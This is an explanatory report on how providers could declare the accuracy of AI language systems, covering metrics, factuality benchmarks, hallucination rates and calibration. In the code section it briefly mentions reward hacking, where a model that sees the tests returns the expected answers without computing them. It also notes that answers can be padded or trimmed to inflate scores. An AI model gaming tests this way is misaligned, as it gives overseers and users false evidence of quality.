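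They also calculated that two systems must differ by about 3 BLEU points to give 80% confidence that human raters would find a significant difference in the same direction. A deployer therefore has little basis for choosing between declared scores of 41 and 42, even if both providers used the same test set.

Metrics do worse on material unlike their training data. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested them on chemical texts and found that their agreement with people was 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 between people. For some languages, different metrics also produce scores that don't match. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), one learned metric had almost no correlation (−0.008) with a GPT-4.1-based scorer for translations from English into Bhojpuri, an Indian language.

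Automatic metrics can select a translation in the wrong language. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used three metrics to pick the best of seven models' translations for each of 3,277 documents. A language identifier flagged 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language, nearly all correctly. Most were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. On earlier human judgements, the three metrics had picked the translation that people preferred only 56–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

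#### Human ratings by type and severity of error

In the MQM scheme (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), trained raters mark each error in a translation and label its category, such as mistranslation or omission, and its severity. A major error usually carries a 5-point penalty and a minor one a 1-point penalty. The wrong rent and the missing "not" would presumably be penalized 5 points each and the paraphrase none, so MQM would put the three outputs in the right order. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark errors and severities without categories, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. The scales run in opposite directions, with 0 meaning perfect in MQM and terrible in ESA (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025).

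Human raters often disagree about where the errors in a translation are. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared independent human annotations of the same translations using F1, a measure of overlap on which 1 is perfect. Raters scored 0.51 for marking overlapping passages at all, 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. They scored only 0.10 on which segments contained no error. These were mostly long segments, and raters who had found nothing serious often disagreed about whether a small flaw counted as an error.

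That last number is a problem for declaring the share of error-free segments, an otherwise attractive measure because any deployer would understand it. *Pterodactyl* (2026), an automatic evaluator, follows WMT26 in treating a segment as error-free if it scores at least 85 in ESA and has no marked error. Two teams of raters might arrive at similar shares, but they would often be counting different segments, so an auditor who rechecked individual cases would find many to dispute. The share of segments without a *major* error seems safer to declare.

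The error count also depends on the raters' tools. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters marked 0.5 errors per segment on their own and 1.6 with AI assistance. Software can now do much of this marking. At WMT25 the best automatic system scored 13% on locating errors, compared with 47% for a second human, but by October 2026 the evaluator in *Beyond Prompts* (2026) had matched experts at about a twentieth of their cost. More providers can therefore afford MQM-style figures.

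Even with good human ratings, the provider has to choose what to average over. Kanojia and colleagues entered their selected translations in WMT26, where human raters scored them. The entry averaged 75.8 out of 100 over segments, placing 13th of 44, but 67.4 over documents, placing 20th. Spoken documents, on which the entry was weakest, made up a fifth of the segments but two thirds of the documents. For an office that mostly translates interviews, the document average is more informative than the segment average, and the score for speech alone, 63.2, is the most informative.

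### Summaries, and what "fluency" means

A summariser has to leave out most of the source, unlike a translator, who has to convey all of it. Two experienced officials summarising the same document would choose somewhat different facts. A low ROUGE score may therefore mean only that the system made a different sensible choice from the person who wrote the reference.

Researchers used ROUGE for a long time anyway. Reiter (2026) reports in *NLG Evaluation* that none of the 25 papers at the text generation field's 1990 conference tested a hypothesis with numbers. By 2010, reviewers expected BLEU in translation papers and ROUGE in summarisation papers. Reiter thinks comparison with human-written references no longer works well, because language models now sometimes write better than the people who supply the references, and a system loses marks when it improves on a reference.

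In the WMT25 results, Lavie and colleagues found that BLEU's agreement with people on which system was better was about 0.15 lower for language pairs whose reference translations human evaluators rated mediocre than for those with excellent references. This fits Reiter's argument rather well, though BLEU's good overall performance at WMT25 may seem to contradict it.

Evaluators have also shifted their attention to false statements, omissions and whether a text suits its context, because almost everything a current model writes is fluent and a readability score is of little use. According to Reiter, ratings on a five-point scale work less well for such problems, and more studies now ask knowledgeable people to mark each fault. For the summary assistant, benefits officers who have read the file would mark every unsupported claim and missing fact.

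A provider could then report several named qualities, but the same name can mean different things. In *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) found that one study used "fluency" to mean whether a question was fluent, another used it to mean grammatical correctness, and a third used it to mean both correct grammar and correct logic. "The rent is €640, so she owns the flat" would be fluent under the second definition but not the third, because it is grammatical but illogical. "Fluency" is therefore as ambiguous in a declaration as "hallucination rate".

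Belz and colleagues drew on three surveys covering 933 evaluation experiments to derive QCET, a taxonomy that defines 114 quality criteria. They count two experiments as measuring the same quality if, given the same systems, task and data, both should give the same result about which system is better. By this test, an experiment in which eight people booked flights and another in which 200 people searched the web measured the same quality, which was how quickly a system lets users finish a task.

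QCET also sorts criteria by what a perfect score would be. For *correctness* criteria, such as spelling, evaluators can count errors, and the best output has none. *Goodness* criteria, such as clarity, have no definable maximum. With *features*, such as complexity, more may be better or worse. A short-story writer may want complex prose, while an official probably doesn't. Correctness criteria seem the most suitable for a declaration, because a deployer can recount the errors. A provider that declares a feature also has to state the target.

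One team that generated short descriptions of holiday accommodation controlled the length and needed five criteria: grammar, informativeness, clarity, absence of additions and consistency with the source. A benefits summary surely needs at least as many criteria.

Belz and colleagues suggest that standards for the AI Act could refer to criteria from QCET, so that an authority or deployer could match a provider's tests against them. Using these criteria would settle what "fluency" means in a declaration, but not whether the provider measured it competently. ISO and IEC are working on their own document on evaluating language systems, ISO/IEC 23282.

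### Code

Programmers can solve one problem in countless ways, but in practice code is much easier to score than a summary because an evaluator can run it. A unit test gives the program a fixed input and compares the output with the correct one.

Suppose an official asks for a program that converts weekly wages to monthly income. For €300 a week, the right answer is 300 × 52 / 12 = €1,300. A program that multiplies by four returns €1,200 and fails. Every program that returns €1,300 passes, whatever its code looks like, so the paraphrase problem does not arise. The usual score is the share of tasks for which the generated program passes all of the task's tests.

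The weak point is the choice of tests. If none of them covers an applicant with two jobs, a program that ignores the second job will pass. A system that can see the tests may also write code that returns the expected answers without calculating anything. Reiter lists this cheating, known as reward hacking, as an open problem in evaluation.

A declared score also needs to state the number of attempts. Many code benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If a system passes 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@1 is 60% but pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. An office that runs the first program the system generates needs the pass@1 figure. That figure measures how often the code does what the tests require, but not whether the code is secure or easy to maintain.

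### Open advice

Advice has no reference answer to compare against and no code to run, so evaluators mainly use a rubric, a list of things that a good or bad answer to a particular question would contain, each worth a number of points. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known example. For 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

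A small rubric for the benefits office might score answers to a tenant who asks what to do about a refused claim. An answer earns 7 points for giving the correct appeal deadline, 5 for explaining how to appeal, and 3 for using plain, polite language, for a maximum of 15. It loses 9 points if it advises her to stop paying rent.

Suppose one answer covers the deadline and the procedure in impenetrable language but also tells the tenant to stop paying rent. It earns 7 + 5 − 9 = 3 points, or 20%. A polite answer with no useful information also earns 3 points. Both would count equally toward the declared average, although only the first could lead to the tenant losing her home. A provider could make this difference visible by separately declaring how often answers meet at least one of the criteria for serious harm.

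A rubric is still a large improvement on word matching. Experts decide in advance what matters, answers lose points for omissions, and a deployer who can read the criteria can object to them. But an answer can be harmful in a way that the experts didn't list.

An average score can hide rare but serious failures. Reiter considers a medical system unacceptable if it gives good output in 99.9% of cases and harmful output in the rest, but a test of 500 questions would often contain no such failure. He also cites a 2026 study of health queries by Bean and colleagues, in which language models did well when researchers gave them the scenario directly and much worse when members of the public described it in their own words.

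### Where one figure is enough

How well a task-specific metric works depends on how tightly the input determines the output and on whether the output can be checked by a test outside the text. Many different programs can satisfy the same request, but a single declared figure still suits code better than translation, because running the program against tests shows whether it works. One pass rate is enough when the tests cover the intended use and the provider states the number of attempts.

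For transcription, word error rate (WER) nearly works as a declared accuracy figure, but it needs a companion figure for invented text, measured on recordings with the pauses and noise of real interviews. For translation, a provider could defend one figure per language pair if human raters produced it, such as the share of segments without a major error. A BLEU or COMET score wouldn't be suitable because a deployer can't convert it into a number of mistakes.

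Summaries need separate figures for false claims and omissions, and people who know the file have to check at least a sample. Open advice needs the same figures and checks, plus a rate of serious harm. When a rare error could make someone lose their home, an official should still review the individual answer, however good the declared figures are.

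## What do factuality benchmarks measure?

Summaries and advice both need a separate figure for false claims. Most published figures of that kind come from factuality benchmarks, which are shared tests of how often a model's statements are true. Factuality means that claims agree with the world, while grounding means that they agree with a supplied document, such as the applicant's file. A summary can have one without the other. If the file contains an old lease with a rent of €640 and the landlord has since raised it to €700, a summary that gives €640 is grounded but false.

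Some factuality benchmarks consist of short questions with one known answer. In others, a checker splits a long answer into claims and looks each one up. In a third kind, the checker compares the answer with a document, which is closest to the summary assistant's task. But the scores a provider can most easily find and quote come from short questions.

### Short questions with one answer

The best-known set is OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions designed to be hard for models and easy to grade (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). *HalluLens* (2025), which introduces a later benchmark, lists SimpleQA's criteria: each question has a single answer that doesn't change over time and is supported by evidence. "In which year did this scientist win that prize?" would qualify, but "What is the minimum wage?" would not, because the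 answer changes.

The model under test replies in its own words. Another language model, called an LLM judge, then compares the reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The judge only has to find one name or number, so differences in phrasing cause little trouble. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and the share of its attempts that were correct.

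*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions. It found that the original questions came from a narrow range of source documents because of the habits of the people who wrote them. It also improved the judge's instructions. Models take the test without search or other tools, so it measures the facts stored in the model itself. An assistant that looks up benefit rules in a handbook is a different system and could make fewer errors, or different ones.

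*AA-Omniscience* (2025) covers professional subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, and draws its questions from authoritative sources in each field. Models again answer from memory, but they lose points for wrong answers and not for refusals. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

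The makers of these tests prefer questions that models get wrong. Wei and colleagues collected SimpleQA "adversarially" against GPT-4's responses, and the questions in SimpleQA Verified come from the same pool, so they were selected the same way. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed "saturated" questions, which models had become too good at answering. Scores fell by 2 points on average, although the models had not changed.

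Selecting questions that models fail is sensible for ranking models, since a question that every model answers correctly can't separate them. But the scores can't be used as accuracy rates for ordinary use. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 everyday questions correctly and a test maker keeps only the 50 it failed. The model scores 0% on the resulting test. A second model also answered 950 correctly but failed only 30 of those 50, so it scores 40%. Users of either model would get a correct answer to 95% of the everyday questions.

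### Why a hallucination rate needs a denominator

Suppose we ask two models 100 questions each. Model A gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Model B gets 40 right and 6 wrong, and abstains on the other 54. We can calculate a "hallucination rate" from these results in at least three ways.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 10 / 100 = 10% | 6 / 100 = 6% |
| questions the model tried to answer | 10 / 100 = 10% | 6 / 46 = 13% |
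| questions the model did not get right | 10 / 10 = 100% | 6 / 60 = 10% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses the definition in the last row, which divides incorrect answers by the total of incorrect, partial and unattempted answers. This measures how often a model answers incorrectly when it lacks the right answer. Model A scored 100% because it guessed every time, and it would still have scored 100% if it had got 99 questions right and one wrong. Model B scored lower because it usually admitted that it did not know.

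That is useful to know about a model, especially because right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but it is a poor guide to how many false answers a user will see. A deployer would be wrong to read Model A's 100% as "always hallucinates", or to choose Model B for its 10% and expect it to answer most questions.

OpenAI has used a different denominator for the hallucination rate. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 49% on SimpleQA for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. These add up to 95%, so OpenAI evidently divided by all the questions, and the model left about 5% unanswered. Under Artificial Analysis's definition, the same answers would give a hallucination rate of 49/54, or 91%.

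*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests descriptions of people, places and other entities, also counts hallucinations as a share of all questions. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described the entity correctly in 38.8% of cases, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. Abstaining lowers the hallucination rate but leaves questions unanswered. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

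A benchmark can count a true answer as a hallucination. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as how often a model answers when it should have abstained. In one of its tests, the model is given 100 questions with no supporting text and is supposed to abstain on all of them, so any answer counts as a hallucination. That rule might suit a benefits assistant that must rely only on the file, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how often the assistant's answers are false.

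#### The results for autumn 2026

Leading models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% to well over 50%. The Claude and Gemini rates below date from late October and come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The GPT-6.2 Astra rate comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

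| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | second to Claude Fable 5.2 | about 20, if accuracy is about 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | about 65% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | about 59% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | below 50% | about 2 to 4 |

Some of the accuracy figures follow from other published scores. If C is the share of correct answers and H is the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is H(1 − C) and the main score is C − H(1 − C). Gemini 4 Carbon has a main score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy is (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11, or about 59%. The same calculation gives 65% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 48. Gemini 4 Argon gave few wrong answers and was outside the top three, the lowest of which scored 46, so its accuracy must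 have been under 50%.

OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a hallucination rate of 55% at maximum effort. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the October results page, 68%, but its hallucination rate works out to about 69%. Its main score of 46 implies that it answered about 22 questions in 100 incorrectly, out of the 32 it did not get right.

Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more correct answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 13 more wrong ones. In the main score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, so Carbon scores higher. It would still score higher if a wrong answer did only a little over half as much harm as a right answer did good. In a benefits office, the harm is probably greater than the good unless officials verify every answer. Declaring only accuracy would make Opus look better, while declaring only the hallucination rate would make Argon look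 best, although it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

### Long answers, claim by claim

A benefits summary may contain 20 claims, so it cannot be graded against a single reference answer. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked each claim separately. They asked models to write biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, including some obscure people. A language model split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a checker tested whether Wikipedia supported each one. The score is the share of supported facts, averaged over the biographies the model agreed to write, so refusals do not lower it.

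Human checkers gave ChatGPT a score of 58% at the time, which is now only of historical interest. Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker whose average score came within 2% of the human average. A provider can therefore score thousands of long answers cheaply. However, a checker can get the average right while misjudging many individual facts, because the claims it wrongly accepts offset those it wrongly rejects.

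In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google extended the idea beyond biographies. Their test set, LongFact, has prompts on 38 topics, written by GPT-4, that ask for detailed answers. They did not select the prompts for being hard, so LongFact lacks the bias of SimpleQA, although prompts that a model wrote are not ordinary use either. Their checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), is also a language model. It works as follows:

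1. It splits the answer into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own. "She moved there in 2021" becomes "Ms Novak moved to Linz in 2021."
3. It drops facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. For each remaining fact, it sends several queries to Google Search, choosing each one in the light of earlier results.
5. It marks the fact as supported or not supported.

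"Not supported" covers false claims and true ones that the search failed to confirm. The method doesn't work at all for a summary of a private person's file, since no web page lists Ms Novak's rent. The provider would have to check the claims against the file instead of searching the web.

#### How the splitting changes the score

Suppose a summary contains the sentence "Ms Novak, a nurse, has rented a two-room flat in Linz since 2021 for €640 a month", but the rent is €940. A checker could split this sentence into six claims: she is a nurse, she rents a flat, it has two rooms, it is in Linz, she has rented it since 2021, and it costs €640. Five are true, so the sentence scores 83%. Another checker might split it into only two claims, one about her job and one about the flat, and score it 50%. A claim-level declaration should therefore specify the splitting method or, better, include a few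 worked examples.

A factuality benchmark also has to define what counts as a claim. "The official may wish to ask for a newer payslip" is advice, which no search can confirm. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) built *VeriScore* to extract only verifiable claims. This avoids marking harmless opinions as errors, but a provider that uses it has to find another way to score the advice.

Judging claims separately can also miss errors in how they are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed that a biography mixing facts about two people with the same name can get a high FActScore, because each fact is true of one of them. Chiang and Lee address this by grouping the facts by person before checking them. The same error could occur in a benefits file if a father and son share a name.

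#### Errors made by the checker

SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Its makers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. If SAFE was correct whenever it agreed with the humans, it was wrong on 24% of the remaining 28%, or nearly 7% of all facts. It was apparently more accurate than the human raters and more than 20 times cheaper.

A checker's error rate of 7% hardly matters when the models under test get 20% or 40% of their facts wrong, but it matters a great deal when a system rarely makes mistakes. Suppose 8 claims in 1,000 are false, and a checker finds all of them but also rejects 2% of the true claims. It will report about 28 errors, and the provider will declare an error rate of 2.8% instead of 0.8%. A checker that overlooks false claims would make the system look better than it is. Newer checkers are surely better than SAFE was in 2024,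 but more accurate systems need more accurate checkers. A provider declaring a claim-level error rate below 1% should have people recheck a sample, including claims that the checker passed.

### Short, trivial and incomplete answers

An assistant can easily raise the share of true claims in an answer without making the answer more useful. A summary with four claims, one of which gives the wrong rent, scores 75%. If the assistant adds 16 true statements such as "rent is payable monthly" and "the applicant has submitted an application", the score rises to 95%, but the rent is still wrong. If the assistant instead cuts the summary to "Ms Novak has applied for housing benefit", the score rises to 100%.

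The FActScore software partly addresses this by multiplying the score of an answer with fewer than 10 facts by exp(1 − 10/n), where n is the number of facts. An answer with five facts, all true, gets 37% instead of 100%, and the one-line summary gets close to 0%. However, the penalty does not address padding. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that obvious or repeated claims can inflate such scores, and its method selects distinct, informative claims before calculating the share that is true. Someone then has to decide which claims are informative, and for a benefits official that depends on the decision to be made.

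Another repair is to add recall, which for a text is how much of what it should contain is actually there. The makers of SAFE combine it with precision, the share of claims with support. If S is the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of true claims that a user would want, then

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

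If K is 20, a short summary with 10 true claims and no false ones has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, for an overall score of 67%. A longer summary with 19 true claims and one false claim has a precision, recall and overall score of 95%, so it ranks above the short one, though it would rank below it on precision alone.

The provider must choose K, and this choice can change the ranking. Google's researchers reported results for K = 64 and K = 178, and at 178 a model must write a very long answer to score well. Their recall also counts any true claim, so 20 trivial but true statements would earn perfect recall when K is 20. This recall measures whether an answer contains enough facts, but the official usually cares whether it mentions a particular one, such as the disability certificate.

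Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *VeriFact* by listing the facts that belong in each answer. They drew on answers written by humans and by strong models, and found that high precision did not always go with high recall. For the summary assistant, an experienced official could list the essential facts in each test file. If a file has eight and the summary includes six of them, the summary's recall is 75%. The lists take time to write, but they remain valid when the provider updates the model.

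Leading models still omit important facts. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a software question-answering test. Artificial Analysis attributed the drop to the model leaving out key facts more often.

Rewarding completeness can encourage models to write too much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that longer answers have more chances to earn points on HealthBench, the rubric test for medical advice. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians' questions, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The right length allowance for a benefits summary might be quite different, but scores should still account for length, because a four-page summary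 may save an official little time over reading the file.

### Agreement with a supplied document

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced Google's FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that is closer to the summary assistant's job. Each task consists of a document of up to about 32,000 tokens, instructions to rely only on that document, and a request for something such as a summary or an explanation. People wrote the 1,719 tasks, which cover medicine, law, finance, technology and retail.

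LLM judges score each answer in two steps. They first disqualify any answer that does not adequately address the request, even if it is faithful to the document. This prevents a one-line summary from passing just because it says too little to contain errors. The judges then fail any remaining answer that contains a claim the document does not support. The original version averaged the verdicts of three judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because a model may favour text like its own.

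The result is a share of answers, normally much lower than a claim-level figure for the same text. A benefits office could use it, because it comes close to measuring how often an official can rely on a summary to contain nothing that isn't in the file. The judges' first step catches an answer that misses the point of the request, but it could easily let through one that omits a single certificate. A true statement from outside the document also counts as an error, so the assistant fails if it adds the correct appeal deadline when the file doesn't mention it. Some offices would agree with that verdict, but others would want the deadline included.

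*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) combines an updated version of this test, with improved judges, with three others. FACTS Parametric tests the model's answers to factual questions from memory, FACTS Search tests its answers using a search tool, and FACTS Multimodal tests its answers to questions about images. The overall FACTS score is the average of the four, so the provider of a summary assistant should quote the grounding score, not the average.

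Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark, comes closer to what a declaration for the assistant would need. It contains 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A panel of three judges scores each document against a list of criteria that covers completeness, and checks it against the source documents. Artificial Analysis says that in the current version, work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination receives no credit. A provider could apply the same rule to its summaries.

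### Prompts that resemble real use

Laboratories also test their models on requests taken from or modelled on real conversations, and publish results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. These tests come closer to the use population than any public benchmark, but that population consists of the requests a general chatbot receives.

OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5 series are a fairly clear example. According to the news site Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 card, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), reports results on thousands of prompts designed to mirror ChatGPT conversations. Both the model and the language model that graded it could search the web.

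| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

OpenAI reported error rates for both claims and responses, so readers can see that one response in 17 has a major error even though the claim-level rate is low. The weak point is the grader that identifies the errors. For the original GPT-5, OpenAI had people assess the claims independently, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This finding supports using the grader but weakens the case for treating human checks as definitive. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between models still seem too small to rely on.

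OpenAI's 2026 system cards describe a harder test, which uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. The GPT-6 Astra card, published in September, reports how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns against reading the absolute rates as production rates, because they will be much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, includes the same test.

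Such a test shows a developer whether the new model still makes the old model's mistakes. It is a worse basis for an accuracy declaration than the earlier test. It leaves out all the conversations in which users noticed nothing wrong, either because the model was right or because its mistakes were plausible. A benefits office would have the same problem if it collected only the summaries its officials had complained about.

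Google and Anthropic have published a different kind of figure. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives scores of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified and 70.5% on the FACTS suite. Anthropic's 2024 card for Claude 3 reports answers to sets of difficult factual questions as correct, incorrect or unsure. Both cards give results on chosen questions, so a deployer cannot compare them with OpenAI's 5.8% to determine which model makes fewer mistakes in practice.

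Even one laboratory's figure for one model can vary. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies, from 3 September, 2% in a copy from later that afternoon, and 4.2% again by the next day. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run.

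That explanation is plausible, but a variation of a few points is as large as Astra's whole hallucination rate. Sol was clearly worse in every copy, so the comparison between the models still holds, but the 4.2% figure is much less reliable. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of the hallucination test and omits even the number of test items. If there were 500 responses, the difference between 4.2% and 2% would be 11 errors and might well disappear in a second run. With 50,000 responses, it would be 1,100 errors, too many to attribute to chance.

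## Can a provider declare calibrated confidence instead?

An average accuracy figure doesn't help an official decide which of the 20 claims in a summary to check. If the assistant showed its confidence beside each claim, she could look up the doubtful ones and trust the rest, provided the confidences were calibrated. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often answers given with that confidence are correct. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain.

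A declaration of calibration would be a useful addition to an accuracy figure but a poor replacement for one, because a perfectly calibrated system can still be unhelpful.

### Scoring the confidences

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

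$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\right|$$

Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10.

Now suppose it attaches 65% to each of those 200 answers. Exactly 65% of them (130) are right, so the ECE falls to zero, but the official learns nothing about which answers to check. Any provider that knows its average accuracy could get a near-perfect ECE this way.

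The Brier score is harder to satisfy. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true belief. The table adds an assistant that gives 120 answers with 95% confidence (114 right) and 80 with 20% confidence (16 right). It also includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. All three assistants are right 65% of the time.

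| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| always 65% | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 95% and 20% | 0 | 0.093 | 0.90 |

The assistant in the last row is clearly the one to buy, but ECE alone can't distinguish it from the useless one above it. The Brier score can, but it also ranks "always 65%" ahead of "90% and 60%", even though the latter's confidences carry a little information. AUROC reverses that ranking because it depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size.

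In a small comparison of stated confidence, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times and asked for a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, mostly because it was badly overconfident. It also did worse than Google's previous generation of models.

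Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected Brier score of someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time. A score worse than this baseline doesn't prove poor calibration. The "always 65%" assistant is perfectly calibrated and far more accurate than a guesser, but its score of 0.228 is also worse than 0.1875. A Brier score depends on how hard the questions are as well as on calibration, so a declared score means little without the test behind it. ECE has a different weakness, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out, because it changes with the number of bins.

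### Confidence in a meaning

In a multiple-choice test, confidence refers to one of four answer options. A summary has no fixed set of options, so the provider has to decide what the confidence refers to.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a string gives the probability of that exact wording. Declaring confidence in a claim requires the probability of the claim, however it is worded. Suppose a model would write "The rent is €640" 40% of the time, "She pays €640 a month" 40% of the time and "The rent is €940" the remaining 20%. No sentence has a probability above 40%, although the model gives €640 a total probability of 80%. Many commercial model developers also withhold the token probabilities, so a provider that builds on their models may be unable to use them.

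A simpler method is to ask the model how sure it is. Researchers call the answer verbal confidence. This works with any model, but the answer is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models pick up the wording of confidence from human text, but not the success rate that goes with each wording. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) supports this for small models. Models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong. Their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence did.

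Larger models score better on *ConfidenceBench*, but it isn't obvious what their confidence percentages measure. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model answered a question and gave its confidence, then chose whether to pass the answer on to a user or abstain. The reported confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

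Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied a much harder setting in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated as at least 50% likely to be within its reach, and estimate its chance on each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. The AUROC was 0.714, which means that if we pair each conjecture the model resolved with each one it didn't, the resolved one had the higher estimate in about 71% of pairs. That is respectable for research mathematics. But the AUROC would be the same if the model had halved all its estimates, so it doesn't show whether the model resolved about 60% of the conjectures to which it gave a 60% chance.

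#### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times. If eight of ten answers give the rent as €640, the provider can use 80% as a rough confidence. Somebody or something has to recognise that differently worded answers agree, and this is the problem that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed. Their method puts two answers in the same cluster if each one entails the other, as judged by a language model. It then computes the entropy of the clusters, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

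$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here p_c is the share of answers in cluster c (or the cluster's probability, when token probabilities are available). Ten answers that all mean €640 have an entropy of 0, even if their wording differs. The entropy is 0.50 if eight answers mean €640 and two mean €940, and 1.61 if the ten answers are split evenly among five different rents.

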